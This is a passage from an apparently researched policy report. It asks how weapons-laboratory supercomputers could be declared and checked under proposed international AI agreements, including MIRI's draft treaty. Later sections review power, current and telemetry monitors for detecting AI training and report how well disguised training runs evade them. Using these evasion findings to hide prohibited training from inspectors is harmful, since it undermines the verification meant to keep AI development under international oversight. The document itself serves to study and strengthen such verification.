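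The 16-chip line follows from these two limits. Sixteen chips could do a small run in a reasonable time but would need years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, which few individuals would spend. A lower line would be safer but harder to enforce, since clusters of fewer than 100 chips may already be hard to find. Sixteen is still twice the number that the 2025 book behind the proposal, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, called clearly safe, according to Article II of the proposal's version on the book's website. Scher and colleagues say the line might have to come down to eight.

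A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of models that existed before the agreement. El Capitan could reach it in about an hour and a half. The limit would allow a model with 70 billion parameters, like the one on Livermore's classified network, to train on about 240 billion more tokens. The laboratory would need approval after the first 24 billion.

### What a weapons laboratory would have to accept

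Article V of the draft would give states 120 days to find all their covered clusters and gather them in declared facilities. Each state would submit a register of its chips and update it at least every 90 days. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, how they are connected, and their serial numbers where available. Large sites could keep their locations and owners, but clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move into larger facilities.

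An accompanying timetable would put the largest clusters under monitoring first. El Capitan would be due on the first day, OceanLight and Venado by day 10, and Matrix, Livermore's small unclassified cluster, by day 100.

Some of these rules fit weapons laboratories badly. Under one, states should try to keep AI chips apart from other computers so that inspectors can more easily tell what the chips are doing. This is impossible in El Capitan, because each of its MI300A chips combines an accelerator and a general-purpose processor in one package. Scher and colleagues accept that this separation is not strictly necessary. They would, however, require a state to give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, and to wait for approval. A foreign inspector could ask to watch when Los Alamos received new racks for Mission.

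The draft's inspecting body, the Coalition Technical Body, would also have to give both the United States and China everything it receives, including the register, without filtering. The IAEA, by contrast, may not pass on to other states what it learns about American nuclear sites.

Article VII requires continuous checks on how declared clusters are used. The checks would depend on how likely a cluster is to run AI and how sensitive it is for national security. More sensitive sites might have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners. Armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which exceed the 16-chip threshold without doing any AI work. Scher and colleagues would still require proof that those sites were not training prohibited models. They also say that different rules for different sites could weaken support for the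 agreement if states thought the rules were unfair.

The two criteria sometimes conflict. Crossroads is very sensitive but poorly suited to AI, so light monitoring might satisfy everyone. Venado is just as secret, which is a reason to keep inspectors out, but it runs language models, which is a reason to inspect it closely. The draft does not give either criterion priority. However, if the available methods cannot provide enough assurance, the chips must be switched off, and inspectors must be able to confirm that they stay off. The owner of a classified machine would therefore lose the use of its chips if the parties could not agree on a method.

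Approval for larger training runs would be even more intrusive. Before a run above 10²² FLOP, the laboratory would have to report all its training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be physically present and approve the run in writing. The draft provides for supervised access and bans removing data, and the notes list classified data among the secrets these restrictions should protect. Even so, a Chinese inspector could review a model trained on American weapons simulations. The technical body could authorise exceptions for safe activities, but the examples given are civilian, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

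### Vetoes, withdrawal and the use of force

The draft contains no national security exclusion, but the United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council in which each member can veto the technical body's decisions. The United States could therefore block a monitoring method that it thought would reveal too much about Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory.

The same council must agree unanimously to any challenge inspection of a suspected site, so either country could also block a search of its own laboratories. This makes the right to inspect much weaker than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where no single state can block an inspection. Britain, France and Russia also have weapons laboratories to protect, but they would have no veto unless they joined the council. The draft leaves the council's later membership to negotiation.

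A nuclear-armed state would lose a great deal by leaving the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and, within that time, hand over its covered clusters or make them permanently inoperable. Since the definition of a covered cluster includes every supercomputer, the United States would, on a literal reading, have to give up the computers it uses to maintain its nuclear weapons. If a state were credibly suspected of developing superintelligence, other parties could sabotage or even bomb its AI hardware as a last resort, and all parties would promise not to treat a proportionate attack as a provocation. A government that might accept this rule for a company's data centre would be much less likely to accept it for a nuclear weapons laboratory.

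### Two versions of the MIRI draft

The version on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website calls the text a treaty, and its Article VII would have a body called the ISIA carry out continuous verification at declared clusters. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body mainly coordinates checks by the parties, so a weapons laboratory could have to admit a rival's staff rather than an international organisation's.

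Both versions name every supercomputer and adjust verification for national security, but only Scher and colleagues describe what lighter checks at a sensitive site might involve. Their version also adds the memory test and a possible remote switch that would let the Executive Council disable chips if it could not verify compliance. The council's unanimity rule would let the United States or China block the switch's use against its own machines, but that country's engineers would still have to install a device in a weapons computer designed to let outsiders turn the computer off.

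### Other research proposals

Baker and colleagues do not draft an agreement, but study verification methods that would work for many possible ones. The inspected party could be a government or a company, and state secrets are among the information they say verification should protect. Their threshold of thousands of AI chips would cover El Capitan and probably Venado. They add that it might be practical to start at hundreds of thousands of chips, which would exclude every weapons computer with a published size.

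One of the hypothetical rules that Baker and colleagues discuss would restrict frontier models specialised for military purposes, perhaps by limiting the use of weapons data in training. This would be more awkward for a nuclear laboratory than a limit on the size of training runs. An inspector can estimate how much computation a run used without knowing its subject, but a rule about weapons data requires some way of checking what the data contain. Baker and colleagues also point out that small models may be good enough for many narrow military tasks, and their methods would not necessarily detect such models.

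In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive work, and that future treaties may have to regulate even that work in detail. They conclude that states cannot yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about verifying rules on AI inside weapons, because inspecting the device would tend to reveal its other secrets.

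One aim they consider for rules on running finished models is to let armed forces prove compliance while revealing nothing else, not even where their computers are. They suggest research on data centres in containers, which inspectors could check before the owner moved them to an undisclosed place. A state would then account for what a machine did without giving its address, whereas a compute declaration normally covers both. This would be less useful for El Capitan, whose address is public and which nobody could move in a container.

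Harack and colleagues also advise governments to avoid putting AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced military hardware, so that inspectors can visit later without causing alarm. A government could follow this advice when it builds a new AI data centre, but the weapons laboratories are adding AI to the computers that hold their most sensitive data.

*Verification Methods for International AI Agreements*, by Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), reviews ten ways to detect unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres. Neither violation depends on who owns the computer, so a secret state machine would presumably count. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic inspections, which could work for a classified machine only if its owner agreed in advance to let someone outside the laboratory measure its activity.

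### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between governments are still at an early stage. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

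Talks like these resemble the first steps of a hypothetical path that Scher and colleagues describe. The two governments would begin with joint statements and limited information sharing. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres involved. Because the reports would cover AI systems and not every large machine, they could leave out a computer that ran only warhead simulations. That computer would come under the rules only when the full agreement took effect.

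President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The accord is voluntary and concerns the companies' internal controls, outside auditors and board committees. It would not oblige the Energy Department to declare anything, even where a signatory's model runs on one of the department's classified machines.

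The table groups these texts by how they would treat state supercomputers. MIRI's allowance of 16 H100-equivalents comes closest to a cap. It applies to everyone and is far less than a weapons laboratory needs.

| Text | Treatment of state machines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Exclude | National defence is outside its scope, and national security is optional |
| EU AI Act | Exclude | Exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
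| US reporting plan (lapsed) | Silent | Neither named nor exempted federal agencies |
| MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues | Declare | Covers every supercomputer, with lighter checks at sensitive sites |
| MIRI draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Declare | Covers every supercomputer, with checks by the ISIA |
| Baker and colleagues | Declare, if large enough | Would account for all use of thousands of AI chips over several months |
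| Harack and colleagues | Declare in part | Armed forces could prove compliance without giving locations |
| Wasil and colleagues | Declare, by implication | Treats any unauthorised data centre as a violation |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Declare, by implication | Automatic inspections require some measurement of activity |
| White House accord | Silent | Commitments concern companies' own controls |

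## What would declaring a classified machine reveal?

Declaring El Capitan's existence and size would tell a rival almost nothing that the United States has not already published, but declaring what the machine does would reveal much more. For China, even declaring existence and size could be a concession, because Chinese officials have never confirmed these facts for some of the country's largest machines.

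### The case for declaring

An agreement that limits computing needs an accurate count of chips at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if inspectors track every new chip from the factory, they need to search for hidden ones only when a state joins. A gap in that first count could therefore last as long as the agreement. Existing estimates have large gaps. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million frontier chips to China as a whole, and another 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners.

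Leaving the weapons laboratories out of declarations would add to the uncertainty. AMD's sales records might show that 44,544 accelerators went to Livermore, but other states couldn't tell whether the laboratory still had them all or had sent 5,000 elsewhere.

Declaring every machine would also treat the parties equally. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) lists JUPITER in Germany and Fugaku in Japan among the ten fastest machines. In the 1960s, both countries objected to nuclear inspections that applied only to states without nuclear weapons. They would have a similar complaint if they had to declare their research computers while Livermore could leave a faster one undeclared.

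The third benefit is fewer false alarms. A machine as large as El Capitan or LineShine would still be visible to satellites if a country left it off its declaration. A rival would see a large, unexplained computing site, perhaps on a military base, and have to guess whether it was a violation.

However, a declaration might not end the suspicion. Baker and colleagues note that a stated use can look suspicious if it is implausible, as it would if an AI company claimed to spend $1 billion of computing on weather simulations. A weapons laboratory that reported only physics simulations on 44,000 AI accelerators might raise the same suspicion.

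### A sample declaration for El Capitan

Most of the entries could come from public sources. The laboratory publishes the machine's specifications, and TOP500 lists its owner and power use. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) reports that the machine fills 87 racks and draws its power from the local grid. The laboratory invited a technology journalist to the launch, and he published photographs of the machine's interior, according to TechRadar's *Tech editor takes close snaps of world's fastest supercomputer*. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) describes the machine's purpose as modelling weapons in fine detail and estimating the uncertainty in their performance.

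In the table, "sensitive" means a rival could use the information even if it is not formally secret. The sensitive and classified markings are inferences, because no government has yet had to fill in such a form.

| Field | Sample entry | Marking | Source for the public part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Secure Computing Facility, Livermore, California | Public; plans of the building and its power supply are sensitive | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
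| Owner | NNSA, part of the Department of Energy | Public | TOP500 |
| Chips | 44,544 AMD MI300A | Public; stocks of spare parts are sensitive | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| Peak rate | 2.79 exaflop/s at 64 bits; 43.7 at 16 bits | Public | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory; AMD |
| Power | 29.7 megawatts during the benchmark | Public; continuous readings are sensitive | TOP500 |
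| Network | HPE Slingshot 11 | Type is public; links to other systems are sensitive | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |
| Operating status | On the classified network since 2025 | Public; dates of shutdowns and upgrades are sensitive | England and colleagues |
| Workload classes | Weapons simulation; some AI | Purpose is public; shares of machine time are sensitive; details of weapons jobs are classified | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory |

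Even the public entries need careful definitions. The laboratory's page lists 44,544 accelerators, but also 11,520 nodes with four accelerators each, which would make 46,080. TOP500 lists 11,340,000 cores, which is exactly 45,000 chips at 252 cores per MI300A (24 ordinary cores and 228 graphics units). The counts may differ because some nodes serve other purposes or because the sources describe the machine at different times. But the lowest and highest counts differ by 1,536 chips, more than 90 times the 16 H100-equivalents that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored. A truthful declaration could therefore look false unless the form specified whether to count chips that were installed, working or available to users.

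Declaring El Capitan would also reveal unusually little for a classified machine. Los Alamos National Laboratory announced the Mission supercomputer about two years before its planned start but did not disclose its number of GPUs or its power use, so declaring it would reveal its capacity for the first time.

### The same form for two Chinese machines

How much China would reveal would depend on which machine it declared. Neither LineShine nor OceanLight is known to be classified. LineShine's operators have already published most of the information a declaration would contain, and Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) names the chief designer, Lu Yutong. Outsiders have had to work out most of the same information about OceanLight from scientific papers.

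| Field | LineShine | OceanLight | Marking for OceanLight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | National centre in Shenzhen | Wuxi or Qingdao | Sensitive |
| Owner | Operated by the Shenzhen centre | Not officially confirmed | Sensitive |
| Chips | 45,360 LX2 processors | About 107,520 SW26010-Pro processors | Public in research papers |
| Peak rate (64-bit) | 2.74 exaflop/s | Probably 1.3 to 1.5 exaflop/s | Partly public, by calculation |
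| Power | 42.2 megawatts | No official figure | Sensitive |
| Network | LingQi | Some link speeds known from papers | Partly public |
| Operating status | In service in 2026 | In use by 2021; present status unclear | Sensitive |
| Workload classes | Some open science; shares unknown | Some open science; shares unknown | Sensitive, and classified if it does secret military work |

The TOP500 list already gives LineShine's location, processor type, speed, power and network. But to declare OceanLight, China would have to disclose where the machine is, who owns it and whether it still has as many processors as it did in 2021. Anyone named in the declaration would also risk new American sanctions.

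The difference partly reflects policy. The United States publicizes its weapons computers, perhaps because they help persuade allies and rivals that its untested warheads still work. China leaves rivals to guess about its own. The United States would therefore have to reveal less new information than China on a form limited to basic facts.

Declaring workloads, however, could reveal more about the United States than about China. El Capitan's main job is weapons simulation, so a breakdown of how its time is used would reveal details of the American weapons programme. If OceanLight mostly serves university scientists, China could report its workload without revealing much that is sensitive. China's most sensitive declaration would be for any large machine at the academy that designs its warheads, where even the first line of the form might be secret.

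### What the sensitive entries could disclose

Reports of machine time could reveal the pace of weapons work. Suppose the share of El Capitan's time spent on weapons simulations rose from a hypothetical 50% in one quarter to 85% in the next. A rival might conclude that designers had found a fault in an old warhead or were preparing a new one. It could compare the dates with budget documents and missile tests to decide which was more likely. Shutdowns and continuous power readings would give similar but weaker clues.

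Network details could help an attacker find a way in. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory already publishes the names of El Capitan's operating system and job-scheduling software, but software versions, security update dates and the points where files enter the classified network would be much more useful to an intruder. The laboratory is also the main data centre for a new classified computing hub that serves the wider weapons programme, so a breach there could have effects beyond the laboratory itself.

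The name of a chip reveals which supplier a laboratory depends on. El Capitan's use of AMD accelerators is already public, but a record of its failures and spare parts would also show how long the machine could run if deliveries stopped.

Addresses also help an attacker locate targets. El Capitan's site is public, but a plan of its substations and cooling equipment would show a saboteur how to stop the machine by cutting its power or cooling. The concern is greater under MIRI's draft, which would permit attacks on AI hardware as a last resort, because the register of sites could be used as a target list. Scher and colleagues cite START I, the 1991 American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, as a precedent for limiting this risk. Under that treaty, the two sides exchanged coordinates and site diagrams through a classified agreement.

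A declaration limited to a machine's existence and capacity would omit its workload, power readings and network details, which are most of what could reveal the pace of weapons work or a security weakness. It would reduce the other two risks, identifying the supplier and helping an attacker target the building, only if negotiators chose carefully how to state capacity and location. Stating capacity in H100-equivalents would conceal the supplier, but inspectors could not then count chips of a named model. The laboratory's address would be less useful for targeting than the building's coordinates.

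MIRI's draft requires a new register at least every 90 days, so rivals could see when a laboratory bought more capacity and perhaps connect the purchase to a weapons project. A yearly report would reveal less about timing but would give a state more time to move chips unnoticed.

Even a minimal entry in a declaration could lead to a request for an inspection, and Scher and Thiergart warn that inspections at military sites are more likely to leak secrets.

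### What American law would allow

The Energy Department owns El Capitan, so there is no private owner who might demand compensation or resist a declaration to protect trade secrets, although contracts with AMD or HPE might contain confidential information. The main legal limits on declaring the machine are the rules on classified information.

The first seven fields of the sample probably contain no Restricted Data, because chip counts and electricity use do not describe how to make a nuclear weapon. Officials could repeat the published entries without special permission. They might have to declassify other details, such as the layout of a secure network, but those rules rest largely on executive orders, which give the President considerable freedom. But a description of the workload that listed jobs by warhead component, material or design problem could contain Restricted Data, which Congress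 protects by statute.

U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* forbids exchanging Restricted Data with other nations unless the Atomic Energy Act's section on international cooperation authorises it. That section, which is included in U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, allows exchanges on civil nuclear technology, excluding weapons design. It also allows exchanges for defence planning and weapons cooperation, but only with countries that contribute substantially to a common defence with the United States, a condition China would not meet.

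In 1994, Congress added a more promising route that lets the Energy Department, with help from the Defense Department, give another nation the Restricted Data necessary for "the verification of a treaty". The President must first determine that sharing the data would promote the security of both countries and would not create an unreasonable risk. The two governments also need a formal agreement for cooperation, in which the recipient guarantees to protect the data. Congress reviews such agreements before they take effect.

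This route would suit an exchange between the United States and China better than a worldwide declaration. The law permits communication with "another nation" and does not mention an international body like the one in MIRI's draft. Lawyers would also have to decide whether an AI agreement that never went to the Senate counted as "a treaty".

The Energy and Defense departments can also jointly remove information from the Restricted Data category if it mainly concerns the military use of nuclear weapons. It is still secret defence information, and another nation can receive it only under the provisions for allied defence planning or for purposes such as treaty verification.

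A treaty would need the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, and they could attach conditions. The President could instead exchange unclassified facts under an executive agreement, but such an agreement would not override the Atomic Energy Act. A detailed inspection system would probably also require Congress to pass a law.

The law implementing the Additional Protocol shows how restrictive Congress might be. The U.S. Code section *Protection of National Security Information and Activities* bars sensitive sites from declaration and forbids giving the IAEA information of direct national security significance about any site associated with the Energy or Defense departments' activities. It also requires the President to assess the security of inspected sites at least every five years. If an AI law included the same ban on sharing information, it would rule out the workload field of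 a declaration and might rule out much of the rest.

A separate law, which has existed in some form since 1996, restricts inspections. Under U.S. Code's *Prohibition on international inspections of Department of Energy facilities* (2025), the Energy Secretary may not let the IAEA inspect a nuclear weapons laboratory until the Secretary certifies to Congress that the inspection will reveal no Restricted Data. The law applies only to the IAEA and does not prohibit written declarations, but Congress could easily extend it to a new AI inspectorate.

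### What Chinese law would allow

China's state secrets law covers more subjects than the American rules on nuclear data. Article 13 of the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) includes secrets about defence, economic development, science and technology. Information qualifies if its release might harm national security or interests in fields such as politics, the economy, defence or diplomacy. A supercomputer's specifications could therefore be secret even if the machine did no military work. The Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, sets the scope of military secrets.

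Article 36 of China's state secrets law could affect a national declaration even if every entry were already public. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that the 2024 revision added a duty to protect data that become secret when combined. OceanLight's processor count has been published in scientific papers, but a complete list of China's large computers would show the size of the whole programme. American rules also let officials classify a compilation of unclassified facts.

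The law allows secrets to be shared with foreigners. The 2010 version required approval from a national or provincial authority and a confidentiality agreement with the recipient. Article 37 of the current version instead refers to "relevant state regulations", which gives the government more room to set terms for a treaty. Opening a secret site to visitors requires separate approval under Article 40.

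Under Article 20, a state body can also declassify a matter it has kept secret in the course of its work by officially publishing it. A confidential declaration to Washington would not declassify the matter, so the declaration would still need approval as a transfer of secrets.

Under these rules, China's leaders can authorise a declaration, but the head of a supercomputing centre has little freedom to make one. China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024) reports that bodies with the power to classify information must now list their secrets. A centre asked to complete the form would presumably check each field against such a list and refer any doubtful entry to a higher authority.

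## Could inspectors check how a weapons machine is used without learning weapons secrets?

A full account of El Capitan's workload could expose the pace of weapons work, so a rival might accept a narrower assurance that the machine has not done a large AI training run. Inspectors would have to tell nuclear simulation from AI training on the same chips without seeing code or data, but they would not need to know what the simulations were about. Sensors can already recognise undisguised training on a single GPU, but the main published experiments did not include a weapons code or a machine close to El Capitan's size.

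### Five ways to account for work that is not AI

In Appendix A.7 of their study, Baker and colleagues briefly list five options for a data centre whose AI chips also do other work. The list is not aimed specifically at weapons laboratories, and most of the options are poorly suited to a weapons code.

The laboratory could move its simulations to chips that are not specialised for AI, such as the general-purpose processors that Crossroads and Lynx already use. But Livermore bought El Capitan for the speed of its accelerators, so moving the work would mean buying another large machine or waiting longer for results. The move might not satisfy a rival either, since Chinese researchers have trained neural networks on OceanLight and LineShine, which have no GPUs.

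The laboratory could simulate weapons with a neural network, which inspectors could then check using methods designed for AI. Such surrogate models can replace parts of a weapons simulation, but not all of it. Training more networks would also add to the AI activity that inspectors are there to limit, and a network trained on weapons data would itself be secret.

The two sides could develop a special protocol for checking weapons simulations, perhaps modelled on proof-of-learning. In that method, a developer saves a model at intervals during training, and a verifier repeats the training between two saved versions to see whether the results match. The method would suit a simulation, which also advances in steps. The verifier could load the state saved at step 10,000, run the code for another hundred steps and compare the result with the laboratory's own. But the verifier would need the code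 and the state of the simulated weapon, both of which the laboratory has to protect.

Inspectors could identify the work as non-AI by analysing the code, the movement of data between chips or the design of the cluster. The laboratory would not let them read the code, and they could learn little from El Capitan's design because it suits both AI and weapons work. They would have to rely on the movement of data and other signals that a sensor can pick up from outside the chip.

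Inspectors could look directly at work that isn't sensitive. This would be enough for Tuolumne, and perhaps for the university research on OceanLight. On El Capitan, it could cover the occasional job whose results users intend to publish, but not the weapons simulations.

### What chip-hours, power and network traffic show

The simplest measurement is the chip-hour, one chip in use for one hour. Baker and colleagues suggest counting chip-hours by metering the electricity supplied to each server, with cameras and seals to reveal tampering. Inspectors would then subtract the chip-hours accounted for by verified work from the total and check whether the remainder is enough for a violation.

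El Capitan has about 390 million chip-hours a year. At the speed estimated earlier, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, would use about 710,000 of them, or 0.18%. Inspectors would have to account for more than 99.8% of the machine's time to rule out a single run of that size. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 91% of the year, so inspectors could rule it out by confirming that the machine had been idle or doing open science for about a tenth of the time. Chip-hours could therefore provide assurance about the largest runs without revealing secrets, but almost none about runs at MIRI's limit.

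Total energy use is a limited guide to how much computing a machine has done, because the energy used per operation varies so much. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested Nvidia A100 chips and found that a joule could power about 50 billion of the most energy-intensive 32-bit operations or 1.3 trillion of the least energy-intensive 8-bit ones. Numerical precision accounted for most of the difference. They did not test 64-bit arithmetic, which weapons codes mostly use and which would probably widen the range.

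The team then calculated how much hidden work inspectors might be unable to rule out with a perfect power meter. In the worst case, it was 116% of what the chip could do in the declared format over the whole period. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format. Extra checks, including re-running the declared work, reduced it to 5.9%, though the laboratory could hardly agree to have its work re-run. If the same fraction applied to El Capitan at 16-bit precision, it would still allow about 8 × 10²⁵ hidden operations a year, 80 times MIRI's limit for one run.

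The pattern of power use over time may reveal more than the total. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate at high power, then draw less while they exchange results, and repeat this about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a program that follows this rhythm even as it drifts. In simulated data, the program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1% of cases. It needed only a meter on the whole facility that took two readings a second.

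The most effective disguise hid training from this program in up to 73% of the five-minute periods, but over a full day the program still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, the disguises that worked best increased the computation needed for the same result by 93 to 267%.

Kimpson and colleagues' program would be harder to use at a weapons laboratory. They warn that it detects a regular schedule, not training itself, so a non-AI program with a similar cycle can also trigger it. The comparison workload in their study was a data centre answering users' requests, which has no steady rhythm. A physics simulation does have one, because the chips update their zones, exchange values at the boundaries and then start the next step. If a weapons code took about a second per step, it could look like a training run for weeks.

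Network traffic could help distinguish simulation from training. In a simulation, a chip mostly exchanges data with the chips that handle neighbouring zones, whereas training usually requires all the chips working on a model to combine their results. The distinction is imperfect because simulations also need some totals from across the whole machine. Baker and colleagues propose devices called network taps, which would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared use. On El Capitan, that data would include the state of a simulated warhead. A tap that recorded only how much data went where would be easier to accept but would give weaker evidence.

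Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the network traffic between groups of chips instead of inspecting its contents. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to one another but only a very slow link to everything else. The slow link would be enough for answering text queries but not for joining a large training run. The same restriction would severely slow El Capitan's simulations, which spread across thousands of chips, but it might work for the smaller clusters that a laboratory uses to run trained language models.

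Measurements taken from outside the machine can leak secrets too. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) notes that attackers have used physical signals to recover the structure of neural networks. A detailed recording of such signals while a weapons code runs might reveal how long its steps take or when designers changed it. Laboratories would therefore prefer slow, coarse meters, though inspectors would often learn more from fast ones close to the chip.

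### How well can sensors recognise training?

Gargiulo and Kulp tested a fast sensor of this kind. They clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings while the GPU trained or ran one of 17 language models or did one of 25 other tasks. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before. The clearest sign of training was a dip in current at the point in a training step when the chip updates the model's parameters.

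The 25 non-AI cases were an idle GPU and single operations, such as sorting a list or multiplying matrices. A weapons code combines many operations, and the mix may change as the simulated explosion develops, so it would be a much harder test.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, came somewhat closer to supercomputing. Their classifier used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. The 1,404 runs covered nine GPU models and included 65 runs of scientific computing, such as simulations of many bodies attracting one another. The classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It also did well on GPU models it had not been trained on, which matters because an inspector could not train it on a classified machine. But all the GPUs came from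 Nvidia and no system had more than eight, whereas El Capitan uses AMD chips that combine two kinds of processor in one package.

Both teams also tried to disguise training. Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier, trained on other disguises, detected at least 99% of cases for three of the four methods. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88%, depending on the model, until they added a rule that raised the rate to at least 98%. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier detected only 43 to 87% of the most sophisticated disguises when it had not been trained on them. Their method also assumes that the readings are genuine, although they come from chips the operator controls. An external probe avoids that problem but needs regular physical access, and covering every chip in El Capitan would require tens of thousands of probes.

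Even a small error rate would produce many false alarms on a machine this large. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly labelled about 3% of other work as training. At that rate, it would mislabel about 12 million chip-hours of work on El Capitan in a year, 17 times what a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs. Inspectors could reduce the problem by ignoring isolated alarms and looking for thousands of chips that appeared to train together for hours. They would have to separate large training runs from small ones anyway, because the laboratories also train small surrogate models, which the agreement would presumably allow.

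*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else. This is attractive for a secret program because the monitor needs a recording of the program's electrical current, not an explanation of what the program does. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the AI training, including training under five kinds of disguise. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

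The method depends on complete recordings of honest work. When Kimpson left the idle state out of the reference recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the GPU's idle time. A weapons laboratory runs many codes and revises them often, and each change could require a new recording. A reference made in a single session also wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

The bigger difficulty is that the verifier must know that nothing prohibited is running while the reference is recorded. Otherwise the monitor may learn to treat prohibited work as normal. Kimpson recommends that the verifier witness the recording, but an inspector who watched an unidentified program run at Livermore would still have to trust the laboratory that it was a weapons simulation. A later alarm would show only that the work was undeclared, not whether it was prohibited. In Kimpson's tests, the monitor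 was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI.

| Study | What it measured | Hardware | Non-AI computing included | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current in the power cables | One Nvidia H200 | Single operations | 97% accuracy among three classes |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine readings from the chip itself | Nine Nvidia models, up to eight GPUs at once | 65 scientific runs, among other non-AI work | 98.2% accuracy, training or not |
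| Kimpson | Current in the power cables | One Nvidia H200 | A few simple programs | At least 99.9% of training flagged as undeclared |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Power of a whole facility | None (simulated data) | None in the main comparison | At least 96% of undisguised runs detected |

Earlier studies have identified jobs on real supercomputers from their power use, according to Kimpson, but they assumed that the operator was not hiding anything.

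### Can numerical precision separate physics from AI?

Article VII of MIRI's draft would let inspectors restrict the numerical precision of a chip's operations to tell AI from other work. This seems well suited to weapons laboratories, because their simulations need higher precision than AI does. If El Capitan were limited to 64-bit arithmetic, it could still run its simulations, but AI training would be much slower.

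Restricting El Capitan to 64-bit arithmetic would slow AI training but not prevent it. The machine's peak speed is about 16 times lower at 64 bits than at 16. At the same utilisation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about ten days instead of 16 hours, and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ would take 14 years instead of 11 months. The restriction would therefore make frontier-sized runs impractical, but not runs at MIRI's limit. The same rule would reduce AI capacity much less on China's OceanLight, which is only four times as fast at 16 bits as at 64.

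Physicists are also moving away from pure 64-bit work. In a mixed-precision calculation, the computer does most of the arithmetic in a faster, less exact format and uses 64-bit steps to correct the result. El Capitan's ninefold gain on the mixed-precision benchmark gives laboratories a reason to use this method. Surrogate models also use low precision within otherwise ordinary simulations. A rule allowing only 64-bit arithmetic would forbid both mixed-precision calculations and these surrogate models.

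Negotiators could allow some low-precision work, but only a tiny amount, because one per cent of El Capitan's year, about 88 hours, is enough for five runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would also need a trustworthy record of which number format the chips had used. A power meter cannot provide this, because a few high-precision operations can use the same energy as many low-precision ones.

### Re-running the work somewhere both sides trust

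Scher and Thiergart propose re-running a sample of logged jobs. This requires a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the jobs' contents, which Harack and colleagues call a "mutually verified data center". The operator would have to supply each job's program and input, along with the recorded output for comparison.

A weapons code and its input might both contain Restricted Data. The United States would have to load them onto computers that Chinese specialists had inspected closely enough to trust and might have altered. American engineers would want to check the machines again after that inspection, and the Chinese specialists would then have reason to worry that the Americans had tampered with them. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order" even when no warhead designs are involved.

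The small trusted clusters that Baker and colleagues envisage might also be unable to load even one saved state from the Ares simulation described earlier. That simulation ran on 2,048 of El Capitan's nodes, which together have about a petabyte of memory. The results might not match exactly either, because thousands of chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The verifier would have to decide how much disagreement to tolerate.

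A match would prove only that the program produced the recorded output. Someone would still have to establish that the program was a simulation and not an AI training run under a misleading name. Software inside the trusted cluster could perhaps examine the code and report only its category, but both governments would first have to agree on that software and on what counts as AI.

### A yes-or-no answer

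Arms-control scientists have faced a similar problem with warheads. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that the warhead is real, but the full measurement would reveal details of its design. The scientists therefore developed the information barrier, a sealed unit containing a detector and a computer that shows the inspector only a result, such as a green or red light. The computer may check for an agreed attribute, such as a plutonium mass above a set threshold, or compare the measurement with a template recorded from another warhead.

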